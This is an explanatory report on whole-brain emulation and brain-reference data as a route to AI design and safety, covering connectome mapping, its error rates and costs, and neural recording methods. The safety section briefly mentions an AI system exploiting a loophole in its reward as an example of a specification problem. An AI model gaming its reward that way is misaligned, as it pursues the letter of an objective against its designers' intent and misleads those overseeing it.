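# Whole-brain emulation and brain data as a basis for AI design and AI safety

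## What brain emulation and brain-reference data are

Whole-brain emulation is the attempt to copy a brain into software by scanning its structure in detail, working out how its parts behave, and running a model faithful enough to act as the original would. No one has yet done this with high biological accuracy for any animal. Brain-reference data consists of measurements of brain wiring or activity that engineers use as a standard, a constraint or a training signal for an artificial system. Emulation needs vast amounts of such data, but the data might help AI developers even if nobody ever builds an emulation.

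The brain data comes from two branches of neuroscience. Connectomics maps how a brain's cells connect, and neural recording captures what those cells do while the animal is alive.

### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a cell that carries signals. It collects input through branching fibres called dendrites and sends output down another fibre, the axon. In most animals with brains, the output consists of spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Spikes are all-or-nothing. The cell's voltage rises as inputs arrive and leaks away when they stop, and the cell fires a spike only if the voltage crosses a threshold. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard model in brain simulation, reproduces only this behaviour and ignores the cell's shape and most of its chemistry.

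An axon usually meets another cell at a synapse, a junction with a very narrow gap. An arriving spike triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving cell more likely to fire (at an excitatory synapse) or less likely (at an inhibitory one). Some neurons also pass current directly to each other through channels called gap junctions. Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, which neuroscientists call plasticity and regard as a main basis of memory. In neuromodulation, other chemical signals, such as dopamine and the neuropeptides, change how neurons and synapses behave, often across large parts of the brain at once.

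A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Researchers can write it as a grid with a row and a column for every neuron, where each entry gives the number of synapses from the row's neuron to the column's neuron. The grid does not include physiological parameters, such as how excitable a neuron is or how strongly a single synapse acts, so researchers have to get these some other way.

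Nervous systems vary enormously in size. Sponges have no neurons, the tiny animal *Intoshia variabili* has as few as four, and elephants have an estimated 257 billion, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the whole field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). For the animals that matter most here, the survey's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives approximate counts of 300 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* (other sources often give 302), 140,000 in the adult fruit fly, 70 million in the mouse and 86 billion in the human. The count increases roughly 500-fold from worm to fly and again from fly to mouse, then more than 1,200-fold from mouse to human.

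The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains and calculated that such a small sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same counting method, implies 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the discrepancy. This uncertainty hardly matters for judging whether emulation is feasible, because the difference between mouse and human neuron counts is far larger.

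### Emulation and simulation

In their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level operations. They define a simulation as matching a system's outward results, and an emulation as also matching the internal causes of those results at a chosen level of description. Zanichelli and colleagues adopted the same distinction.

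The roadmap defines simulation and emulation formally in a footnote. A system has a state x that changes by a rule f as inputs I arrive, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, from nearly the same starting state and the same inputs. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This condition excludes a model whose inner workings are wrong but whose G is chosen to produce the right outputs.

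This definition is hard to meet for real brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state grows until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, in which the model's error must be smaller than the brain's own noise. A model that passes does something the original brain might have done, but not necessarily what it did.

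To show why the distinction matters, Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on one person's diary. The model learns to reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory from its stored trace or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to recover the memory, because many different brain states could have produced the same text. A longer diary would help mainly with situations like those it already describes. Nobody has an emulation with which to test this comparison, but the reasoning applies to any system that learns from behaviour alone.

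Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* classes today's chatbots as simulations in this sense, because they imitate human output with an architecture that has very little in common with brain tissue. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a complete database of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, would in principle be enough to emulate it, even if no one knew why a patch of cortex is organised as it is. They add that in practice researchers would need some theory to know which data to collect. But their argument implies that someone could have a working emulation without being able to identify what in it produces traits such as caution or kindness.

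Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a brain can be emulated without copying every physical detail, just as a program that emulates an old computer reproduces its memory and processor but not the currents in its transistors. This requires scale separation, meaning that there is a scale below which the details stop affecting what happens above. Lasers have this property but turbulent fluids do not, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains turned out to resemble turbulence. They list eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants placed the requirement between level 4, networks of spiking neurons, and level 6, which adds ion channels and the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites. Two were more hopeful about coarser models,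 and two thought that the states and positions of protein complexes might be necessary at first. The poll is weak evidence, and seventeen years later Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the question as unresolved.

### What counts as an emulation, and what it takes

The 2008 roadmap ranked levels of success in brain emulation. The lowest levels are databases: an inventory of parts, a complete scan, and the two combined. The next levels, in ascending order, are a model that shows basic brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of sleep, one with the full behaviour and learning capacity of its species, and one recognisable as a particular individual. Sandberg and Bostrom also listed emulations that could fill a person's job, have experiences, or count as the same person, but they declined to examine these.

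The 2025 survey has a single threshold, the "minimal brain emulation". As Zanichelli and colleagues summarise it on their website, such a model must:

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single electrical unit, as the leaky integrate-and-fire model does;
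- operate at the timescale of spikes.

A model that meets this standard may still be a bad emulation. Faithfulness, or how well its predictions match the living animal, is measured separately.

This definition sets a fairly low bar. In this summary form, it includes neither plasticity nor neuromodulation, so a minimal emulation could be unable to learn. It also fits the worm poorly, because biologists think only a few of the worm's neurons spike. In his own guide, Schons, who led the survey, uses a stricter working definition that includes neurons with many electrical compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and a virtual body.

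"Whole brain" has no fixed meaning either. In their paper, Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold at 90% of the neurons, while their website sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a scale from Warwick researchers that grades models by how detailed, complete and updatable the underlying biological measurements are, not simply by how many neurons the model contains. A claim that someone has "emulated" a brain therefore means little unless one knows which of these standards the speaker has in mind.

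Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three capabilities: recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model that combines the two, preferably in a body that can sense and move. Researchers who want both kinds of data from the same animal have to record its activity first, while it is alive, because mapping its brain at the resolution of synapses requires killing the animal, preserving the brain chemically and cutting it into sections tens of nanometres thick.

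The 2008 roadmap split whole-brain emulation into scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating, and left the model's parameters to be worked out in the interpretation step. By 2025, recording brain activity had become a separate capability. Recordings provide firing rates, timing and synaptic properties that researchers cannot get from connectivity alone, and researchers can also test the finished model against them.

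### What an AI developer could take from a brain

A developer interested in brains need not want the whole thing. The usual way to sort the options comes from David Marr, a vision scientist who argued that one can describe any information-processing system at three levels. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* illustrates them with his example of a cash register. At the computational level, which concerns the task, the machine does addition, and the theory of addition explains what a right answer is. At the algorithmic level it adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum exceeds nine. At the implementation level it is wires and transistors. The same task permits many algorithms, and the same algorithm runs on many kinds of hardware. (The number three is not sacred: Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had counted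 four, with a separate level for the mechanisms between algorithm and hardware.)

Under this scheme, a developer could copy four things from a brain. At the level of the task, they could copy its objectives, meaning whatever its learning and motives work towards, and leave the rest to ordinary engineering. At the algorithmic level, they could copy its representations, the patterns of activity in which it encodes a face or a sentence, perhaps by training an artificial network until its internal activity resembles recordings of brain activity. At the level of implementation, they could copy its wiring, using the connectome as the layout of an artificial network. The fourth option is emulation, which copies the wiring and physiology together in the expectation that the algorithms and objectives will come with them.

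Wiring is the hardest of these to classify because, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes, neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. One can change a cash register's transistors and keep its rule for carrying digits, but a neural network's pattern of connections is a large part of its procedure. A copied connectome might therefore carry some of the brain's algorithm with it, though only experiments can show how much. It might carry very little if the parameters missing from the map largely determine what the brain computes.

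### Why anyone links this to AI safety

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed neuroscience, economics, philosophy and the prospect of backing up individual people as reasons for emulation. They did not list safety, and they mentioned AI mainly as an application for partial results and as a technology that might arrive first. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people now hope for AI systems whose architecture mirrors our own, which might make them easier to align with human values.

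*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes the case most fully. It argues that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope with unfamiliar situations, usually explore without getting killed, grasp what others mean and cooperate. If these behaviors depend on how the brain is built and how it learns, studying the brain may show engineers how to reproduce them. The paper groups the possible benefits under three aims from a framework that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2018.

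**Robustness** means that a system responds safely to unexpected inputs, including those an adversary has designed to mislead it. It also covers safe exploration and the system's ability to estimate its own uncertainty. **Specification** means getting a system to pursue what its designers intended rather than follow their instructions literally. A system that exploits a loophole in its reward has a specification problem. **Assurance** means being able to check that a system works as intended, for instance by examining its internal workings or detecting unusual behaviour once it is in use.

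The table below matches the four borrowings with the proposals that Mineault and colleagues evaluate. They label a proposal "simulation", in a looser sense than the one above, if it would copy a mind with all its safety-relevant properties. They expect such proposals to be relevant to all three aims.

| What AI would take | Marr's level | Proposals | Safety aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Computational | Infer the brain's loss and reward functions; retrace the evolutionary curriculum | Specification |
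| Representations | Algorithmic | Build digital twins of sensory systems, which predict a brain area's responses to new inputs | Robustness |
| Representations | Algorithmic | Fine-tune AI models on brain data | Specification, robustness |
| Wiring | Implementation | None on its own; the connectome enters through detailed biophysical models | |
| The whole brain | Implementation, partly algorithmic | Build biophysically detailed models; build digital twins of brain and body | All three |

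Another proposal is to use neuroscientists' methods for studying brains to check that artificial networks behave as intended, without copying anything from the brain.

Mineault and colleagues doubt that any single level is enough. Detailed simulation of a whole brain is probably many years away and would use computing power very inefficiently, while relying on objectives or algorithms alone could miss the detail that makes brains robust. They also admit that many of the proposals are at an early stage and exist mostly in white papers, blog posts and short talks.

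Humans wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and the paper acknowledges that a faithful copy of a human brain would reproduce these tendencies. Choosing an admirable person to copy would not reliably prevent this, because a copy with small physical errors, or one that meets different circumstances, may turn out differently, much as identical twins do. The paper instead proposes copying only selected traits, such as the robustness of perception or the capacity for cooperation. This requires knowing which features of the brain produce those traits. According to the paper, selection is most straightforward at the levels of task and algorithm. For whole-brain models, it would depend on tools that could find and adjust particular traits inside a copied brain, which the paper calls speculative. For now, then, the more completely a project copies a brain, the less control its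 developers have over which human traits are copied.

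## How a brain's wiring is mapped, and which brains have been

A developer who wants to copy a brain's wiring, on its own or as part of an emulation, has to start from a connectome. Researchers have made nearly all existing connectomes with electron microscopes, because the structures are too small for a conventional light microscope, which blurs together objects less than about 200 nanometres apart (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). In a fruit fly, the thinnest branches of a neuron are narrower than that, and the gap at a synapse is 10 to 20 nanometres.

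Two recent maps of adult flies are the most developed examples of the method. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps a male's brain and ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps the same structures in a female. Both teams published their error rates, so readers can see what goes wrong at each stage and how much of it later stages correct.

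### From tissue to images

Technicians first dissect out the nervous system, fix it with chemicals that hold its structure in place, and stain it so that the membranes show up. Damage at this stage is permanent, so teams prepare more samples than they need. Berg and colleagues examined 44 samples by X-ray, paying special attention to the fragile neck between brain and cord, and kept the best one. Even in that sample, flaws near the edges prevented them from reconstructing a small number of cells, including some of the eye's photoreceptors.

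The two teams sliced their flies differently. Berg and colleagues used a heated knife to cut the male's nervous system into 66 slabs, each a fiftieth of a millimetre thick. For about a year, seven electron microscopes repeatedly scanned the face of each slab and shaved off about 8 nanometres with a beam of ions to expose the next layer. This produced 160 trillion voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, each 8 nanometres on every side. Bates and colleagues cut the female's nervous system into 7,010 sections, collected them on tape, and imaged each one by passing electrons through it. Their voxels measure 4 nanometres across the section but 45 in depth, and this coarser depth resolution can make a thin fibre hard to follow from one section to the next. The shaving method avoids that problem, but it destroys each layer to reach the next, so nobody can retake a bad image. The female's sample also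 lacked the outermost layer of the visual system, so the map is missing about 9,390 neurons.

Software then has to put the pieces back together. Each cut deforms the tissue and destroys a little of it. Berg and colleagues had cut the brain and the cord in perpendicular directions, and the two surfaces met at the neck at an angle of about 25 degrees, so the team had to warp the digital volumes to join them. In International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Michał Januszewski of Google, who worked on the male map, explained that a generative model fills in the gaps between slabs so that later software can treat the tissue as continuous. This thin layer of filled-in tissue is a guess, and a bad join can attach a fibre to the wrong continuation on the other side of the cut.

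### From images to a wiring diagram

The next step, segmentation, determines which voxels belong to which neuron. The male fly project used flood-filling networks, which start from a single pixel and work outward to find all the others that belong to the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). These networks can break one neuron into pieces (a false split) or fuse two neurons into one (a false merge). If developers make the software join pieces more readily, it produces fewer false splits but more false merges. Gerald Rubin, a senior author of the male map, told reporters that proofreaders kept asking for a "less greedy" version, because pulling merged neurons apart takes more work than joining fragments.

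Other networks detect synapses. A fly synapse usually has one sending site facing several receiving sites, and in the male fly the software found 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites. The team checked a sample by hand, labelling every synapse in 114 small cubes of tissue from 81 regions. Precision was 0.82 and recall 0.81, meaning that about 18% of the connections the software reported were false and it missed about 19% of the real ones. In the female, Bates and colleagues measured a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.78. Two neurons that share fifty synapses will still appear connected if the software misses ten, but a connection that rests on a single detected synapse is much less reliable. The errors can also cluster. The male fly's detector at first performed badly in one layer of the visual system, where some synapses look different from those in its training data,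 and the team had to train another detector for that layer.

Proofreading comes next and takes the most labour. For the male fly, 29 experts spent about 44 person-years on it over three years. They first attached stray cell bodies to their main fibres, then separated false merges, joined the large branches, and finally worked on the small fragments. They tried to attach every fragment that had at least 100 synaptic connections. The benefit of attaching fragments falls quickly below that size, so the team trained a program called AutoProof on the proofreaders' decisions and let it attach about 200,000 small fragments without individual checks, at an estimated error rate of 3%. This replaced roughly four person-years of work but raised the share of fully traced connections by only about 1.3%. About 84.6 million fragments remain unattached, most of them with very few synapses.

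Anatomists then sort the neurons into cell types by comparing their shapes and connections with those in earlier maps. Berg and colleagues distinguished 11,691 types. The boundaries between types are partly a matter of judgement, but they seem to be becoming more stable. The team had to revise about 4% of the labels in an earlier female map, whereas the previous such exercise revised more than 44%. For about a third of the neurons that ascend from the cord to the brain, the team found no confident match in the female brain map, because their branches there are too small to compare.

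The last stage predicts which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. Electron microscope images contain little molecular information, so the team trained an image classifier on synapses from cells whose transmitter was already known. The classifier picks one of seven transmitters for each synapse, and each neuron gets the label that most of its synapses received. The team left out cells known to release more than one transmitter, so the classifier had no examples of such mixtures to learn from. The recommended labels mark predictions of serotonin and octopamine as unclear, because there was too little data to validate them. Both are neuromodulators, so the map is least reliable for a class of signals that an emulation might need.

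### How complete a "complete" connectome is

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, by Berg, Beckett and colleagues, published in the journal *Cell* in September 2026, presents the final version of the male fly map. Press coverage gave conflicting counts of its connections. International Business Times reported more than 300 million, Januszewski and Jain gave 125 million, and *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, from the British public research funder UKRI, gave 124 million.

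The 2025 preprint by Berg and colleagues probably explains the difference. It reports 312 million detected receiving sites, but only 40.1% of the connections, or about 125 million, run between two neurons that the team had traced. The larger count therefore includes connections where at least one end sits on an orphaned fragment. A third count, 25.6 million, includes each pair of connected neurons once per direction, however many synapses they share. An engineer who used the map as the layout of a neural network would have to assign strengths to these 25.6 million connections, each of which represents about five synapses on average.

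The map includes nearly all the neurons, but many of their fine branches remain untraced. Of the 141,780 cell nuclei that the software attributed to neurons, 98.9% belong to a proofread cell. The team traced 94% of the sending sites, which are mostly on thick fibres, but only 42% of the receiving sites, which are on fine branches. The female brain-and-cord map is even less complete, as Bates and colleagues had identified the cells on both sides of only 18% of its synapses.

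How much this matters depends on whether the missing connections are a random sample. Some evidence suggests that they nearly are, at least for averages over cell types. When Bates and colleagues compared the normalised number of synapses between matching pairs of cell types, their map agreed strongly with earlier ones, which would be unlikely if the losses had removed particular pathways. But the losses vary across the brain. In the male fly, neurons that send their output to the regions for smell, navigation and memory have many more of their targets traced than neurons elsewhere in the central brain. Raw synapse counts from different regions therefore can't be compared without correcting for this difference.

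### Which nervous systems have maps

The first connectome was that of the worm *C. elegans*. Rubin, then a graduate student in the Cambridge laboratory that mapped it, recalled in press coverage of the fly connectome that the group bought a large computer for the job and took about two years to realise that it was hopelessly weak. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the machine had 64 kilobytes of memory. The biologists traced the neurons by hand on printed photographs with coloured pens, and the project took 15 years. The connectome they published in 1986 was a composite of five worms, including one larva and one male.

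The table lists the main existing maps. The figures for the worm, zebrafish, mouse and human come from the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. The synapse count for the female fly brain comes from *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, a paper from the FlyWire project. In that project, research groups around the world first proofread the neurons they cared about, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest.

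| Map | Neurons | Synapses | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans*, first published 1986 | about 300 | about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscle, 600 gap junctions | Complete; about ten later datasets from individual worms |
| Female fly brain, 2024 | about 140,000 | about 130 million | Proofread; no nerve cord |
| Female fly brain and nerve cord, June 2026 | 155,916 | 18% have identified cells on both sides | Proofread, in part only roughly |
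| Male fly brain and nerve cord, September 2026 | about 166,700 | 312 million detected, about 125 million with both neurons traced | Proofread |
| Larval zebrafish brain | about 100,000 | no final count | Several whole brains imaged; proofreading under way |
| Mouse visual cortex, about 1 mm³, 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million | Small fraction proofread |
| Human temporal cortex, about 1 mm³, 2024 | about 16,000 | no proofread count | 104 neurons fully proofread |

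Complete maps also exist for the fly larva and, as Bates and colleagues note, for sea squirts and comb jellies, whose nervous systems have only thousands or tens of thousands of synapses. The male fly's map includes the nerve cord, and the teams that mapped the male and female flies used different microscopes and detection software, whose sensitivity is adjustable, so the gap between the two synapse totals does not reflect a sex difference of that size.

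The zebrafish larva is likely to be the first vertebrate with a finished map. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain described a fully proofread map as upcoming. Their group has released a preliminary dataset that combines the wiring and activity of a single fish. The mouse sample also includes recordings from the living animal.

Zanichelli and colleagues give two different figures for the human sample's share of the whole brain, 0.00007% and 0.000001%. Their storage estimate for a human brain implies a volume of 1.0 to 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so one cubic millimetre is between 0.00007% and 0.0001% of it. The first figure is therefore about right. The second may be a fraction, one part in a million, mislabelled as a percentage. The mouse sample is about 0.2% of the brain, a share more than two thousand times larger, but it is still a small part of one area.

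Each of these maps also describes only one animal, except the first worm map, which combines five. Studies cited by Zanichelli and colleagues found that genetically identical worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, even though their neurons touch in mostly the same places. Researchers have barely begun to compare flies. UKRI reports that about 95% of the cells in the fly brain are common to both sexes. But with so few flies mapped, it is hard to tell which features are typical of the species and which are peculiar to one fly, and a developer who copies a connectome copies both.

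### Three ways to cut the cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron, a 165-fold fall over about four decades. The projection on the survey's website is about $1 per neuron by 2030, a further hundredfold fall in around five years. That projection depends mainly on three new methods, not on extrapolating the old trend.

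Expansion microscopy uses a light microscope instead of an electron microscope. Researchers infuse the tissue with a polymer that swells in water and pulls the structures apart evenly, until a light microscope can distinguish them. The strongest protocols enlarge tissue about twenty times in each direction, and some have reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres, enough to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex. Light microscopes can be much faster than electron microscopes, and the method preserves proteins that researchers can label, which helps supply the missing molecular information. The drawback is that the tissue's volume grows 8,000 times, so a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre would swell to about four litres, all of which would have to be scanned. Separate systems have imaged whole mouse brains orders of magnitude faster than electron microscopes could, but at lower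 resolution. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed combining that speed with high resolution as work to be done.

Protein barcodes are meant to reduce proofreading. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, delivers a set of proteins into brain tissue so that each neuron ends up with its own combination, which coloured antibodies then make visible. When a thin fibre is broken in an ordinary image, a proofreader has to guess which of several fragments continues it. With barcodes, software can look for the fragment with the same colours, even across a gap, as researchers have shown in a proof of concept. How much this would reduce proofreading across a whole brain depends on how many neurons take up the proteins and how often two neighbours end up with combinations too similar to distinguish.

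PATHFINDER, Google's system for tracing neurons automatically, also aims to reduce proofreading but needs no change to the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest automatic tracing methods have cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more. They conclude that proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain now costs about as much as imaging it. Januszewski and Jain say that adding synthetic neurons to the training data has since made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate.

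X-ray microscopy is a fourth candidate, at an earlier stage of development. It can image much thicker pieces of tissue, which would make most of the slicing unnecessary, but it has resolved individual synapses only under specialised laboratory conditions.

### What a mouse would take

The mouse brain is the next big step for connectomics, and images of the whole brain would occupy about one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. If one cubic millimetre is 0.2% of the brain, the whole brain is about 500 cubic millimetres. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, 100,000 voxels fit along each millimetre, so a cubic millimetre holds 10¹⁵ voxels and the brain holds 5 × 10¹⁷. At two bytes per voxel, that comes to 10¹⁸ bytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the same figure for the mouse, and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human brain.

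Storage needs fall with the cube of the voxel width, so 20-nanometre voxels would need an eighth as much storage as 10-nanometre ones, but some of the thinnest fibres would be lost. The best compression methods shrink the data by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce an exabyte to about 8 petabytes. Storage is therefore expensive, but it is probably not the obstacle to mapping a mouse brain.

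In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate for mapping the whole mouse connectome in which human proofreading made up most of the cost. Twenty electron microscopes would run in parallel for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Proofreading would add $7–21 billion, and the project could take up to 17 years. An Asimov Press essay that summarises the estimate argues that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could now produce a full map in about five years for $100 million. The table converts these estimates to the same unit, assuming 70 million neurons.

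| Basis | Cost per neuron | Whole mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| Recent zebrafish projects | about $100 | $7 billion |
| Wellcome Trust, 2023: imaging | about $3–4 | $200–300 million |
| Wellcome Trust, 2023: proofreading | $100–300 | $7–21 billion |
| Asimov Press, everything included | about $1.40 | $100 million |
| Projection for 2030 | about $1 | $70 million |

Wellcome's figure is close to what today's cost per neuron implies, and over 95% of it is for human proofreading. The $100 million claim therefore depends mainly on software and barcodes doing nearly all of that work. Even if proofreading were free, Wellcome's imaging alone would cost two to three times the new total, so light microscopes would also have to be cheaper and faster than the twenty electron microscopes. The schedule is a further assumption, because Wellcome allowed five years for the imaging alone.

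The fly projects give an idea of how large the first assumption is. At the male fly's rate of about 3,800 neurons per person-year, 70 million neurons would take more than 18,000 person-years. This is an underestimate, because mouse neurons are larger and more complicated in shape. Rubin has said he hopes a team of about 50, the same size as the fly's, will be enough for a mouse. Over five years that would be 250 person-years, so each person would have to get through more than seventy times as many neurons a year as on the male fly.

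PATHFINDER might supply an improvement of this size, but it is unclear whether its published rate refers to hours of computer time or of human work. Asimov Press gives the rate as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. A mouse brain contains 500 billion cubic micrometres, so it would take about 7.4 million hours. If these are hours of computer time, 170 machines could finish in five years. If they are hours of human work with the software's help, paying people even $20 an hour would cost about $150 million, more than the proposed budget for the whole project.

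Current efforts aim to map blocks of 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain, which will test the competing cost estimates. If cost is proportional to volume, the $100 million claim for a whole mouse brain implies about $2 million per block. The project list by Zanichelli and colleagues puts such a block at $10 million and up, which would scale to at least $500 million for the whole brain. Some of the difference could come from equipment and software that a team pays for only once. But the same list puts a first mouse connectome at "$100 million and up", so $100 million is better read as the lower end of the range than as the expected price. Even at $1 per neuron, a human brain would cost $86 billion.

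## Recording neural activity and matching it to wiring

Researchers record neural activity in living animals to get the firing rates and synaptic strengths that a connectome lacks. An ideal recording would capture every spike of every neuron for weeks while the animal moved freely. Existing methods all sacrifice some coverage, speed, duration or freedom of movement.

### How the main methods work

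In calcium imaging, researchers film neurons through a microscope. They use a virus or genetic engineering to make the neurons produce a protein, usually a version of GCaMP, that glows when it binds the calcium that flows into a neuron as it fires. The glow is bright enough for one microscope to follow large numbers of cells, but it lags behind the spikes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a common version takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak brightness and 150 to fall by half, whereas a spike lasts about one. Several spikes in quick succession therefore blur into a single flash.

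Mouse brain tissue scatters light, so most mouse experiments use two-photon microscopes. These use infrared light, which scatters less, and the protein glows only at the focus, where two photons arrive almost simultaneously. They can image 600 to 800 micrometres into the cortex. The microscope has to move its focus from point to point, so recording more neurons leaves less time and laser power for each one. The light also bleaches the protein and can harm the cells.

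Electrode probes detect voltage directly. A modern probe, such as the widely used Neuropixels, is a thin shaft with many contacts that record the spikes of nearby neurons with millisecond precision. It misses neurons far from the shaft. To cover more of the brain, researchers combine recordings from many animals. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of 11 laboratories, inserted probes 547 times in 115 mice to sample 267 brain areas during one task. Such a dataset shows what each area does, but it can't show how all the areas interacted in any one mouse.

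Voltage imaging is meant to combine the coverage of a microscope with the speed of an electrode. It uses a glowing protein in the cell's membrane that changes brightness with the voltage, so it can reveal single spikes and even inputs too weak to cause one. But the membrane holds little of the protein, and a 100-millivolt change alters the brightness by only 2 to 50%, whereas calcium signals can change by more than 1,000%. Researchers compensate with stronger light, which damages the cells and usually limits a session to minutes.

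| Method | Neurons recorded at once | Samples per second | Duration | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium imaging | Up to about 1 million | 1–30 | Hours, repeatable for months | Head usually fixed |
| Electrode probes | Hundreds to a few thousand | 10,000–50,000 | Hours; some implants last years | Possible, but motion degrades the signal |
| Voltage imaging | About 300 in mouse cortex, 25,000–33,000 in larval zebrafish | 200–400 | Usually minutes | Head usually fixed |
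| fMRI | No single neurons | About 0.1 in effect | About an hour | Lying still |
| EEG | No single neurons | 250–1,000 or more | Hours to days | Moderate |

Microscopes small enough for a mouse to carry on its head typically record only about 1,000 neurons. Zebrafish larvae swim in bursts of up to 10 centimetres per second, and they swim less and more slowly when researchers move the chamber to keep them in view. The largest recordings therefore come mostly from animals that are held still and shown images, so they cover only a narrow range of the behaviour that a brain emulation would need to reproduce.

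The last two methods in the table cannot distinguish individual neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which changes where neurons have been active. Even a high-resolution scan averages tens of thousands of neurons in each cubic millimetre, and the blood's response takes about ten seconds to rise and fall. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to track the brain's electrical activity in real time, but the skull blurs the signal over a centimetre or more, mixing signals from millions of neurons. Together, the two methods still supply most human data because they need neither surgery nor genetic engineering. Researchers can record single human neurons only in clinical settings, and only in tiny patches of tissue.

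### How much of a brain researchers can record

As of September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had recorded, at single-neuron, single-spike resolution, more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Calcium imaging covers about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm, mostly those in the head. In mice, one group has filmed the upper surface of the cortex twice a second, capturing about a million neurons, or between 1 and 2% of those in the brain. The adult fly is harder to image than larval zebrafish because air-filled tubes and fat in its head interfere with the light.

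The share of a larval zebrafish's neurons that researchers can film has hardly changed since 2013, when they first filmed about 80,000 of roughly 100,000 neurons once a second. Most progress since then has been in speed. In 2023 a group used voltage imaging to film between a quarter and a third of the neurons 200 times a second, although it presented data from only one fish.

To compare such different experiments, Zanichelli and colleagues adapted a measure called the information rate. It multiplies the number of neurons recorded at once by the number of samples per second, counting at most 200 samples:

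R = N × min(f, 200)

For the million-neuron mouse recording, R is 1,000,000 × 2, or 2 million. For an electrode experiment that records 1,000 neurons, the cap applies and R is 1,000 × 200, or 200,000. The maximum for a mouse brain of 70 million neurons is 70,000,000 × 200, or 14 billion. The million-neuron recording therefore reaches about 1/7,000 of the maximum, and the electrode experiment about 1/70,000. The same calculation applies to the smaller animals.

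| Recording | N × samples per second | R | Share of the animal's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium imaging | 150 × 1.7 | 255 | 0.4% |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium imaging | 70,000 × 1 | 70,000 | 0.35% |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage imaging | 30,000 × 200 | 6 million | 30% |
| Mouse, calcium imaging | 1,000,000 × 2 | 2 million | 0.014% |
| Mouse, electrode probes | 1,000 × 200 | 200,000 | 0.0014% |

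The ranking depends on the cap. Without it, 1,000 neurons sampled 10,000 times a second would score 10 million, five times the score of the million-neuron recording. The measure also doesn't account for how long a recording lasts, or for the difference between a blurred calcium reading and a sharp voltage reading. It is useful mainly for showing orders of magnitude.

Information rates have grown about a hundredfold since 2008. At that pace, imaging would need about 33 more years to reach the mouse maximum, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to interfere and doubt that anyone will record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron in the foreseeable future. In *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) likewise call it unrealistic to record every relevant variable from one subject, though they note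 that recent work on the worm and the larval zebrafish has moved in that direction. They add that even a perfect recording would be too narrow, because one animal's lifetime is too short to sample all the situations its brain evolved to handle.

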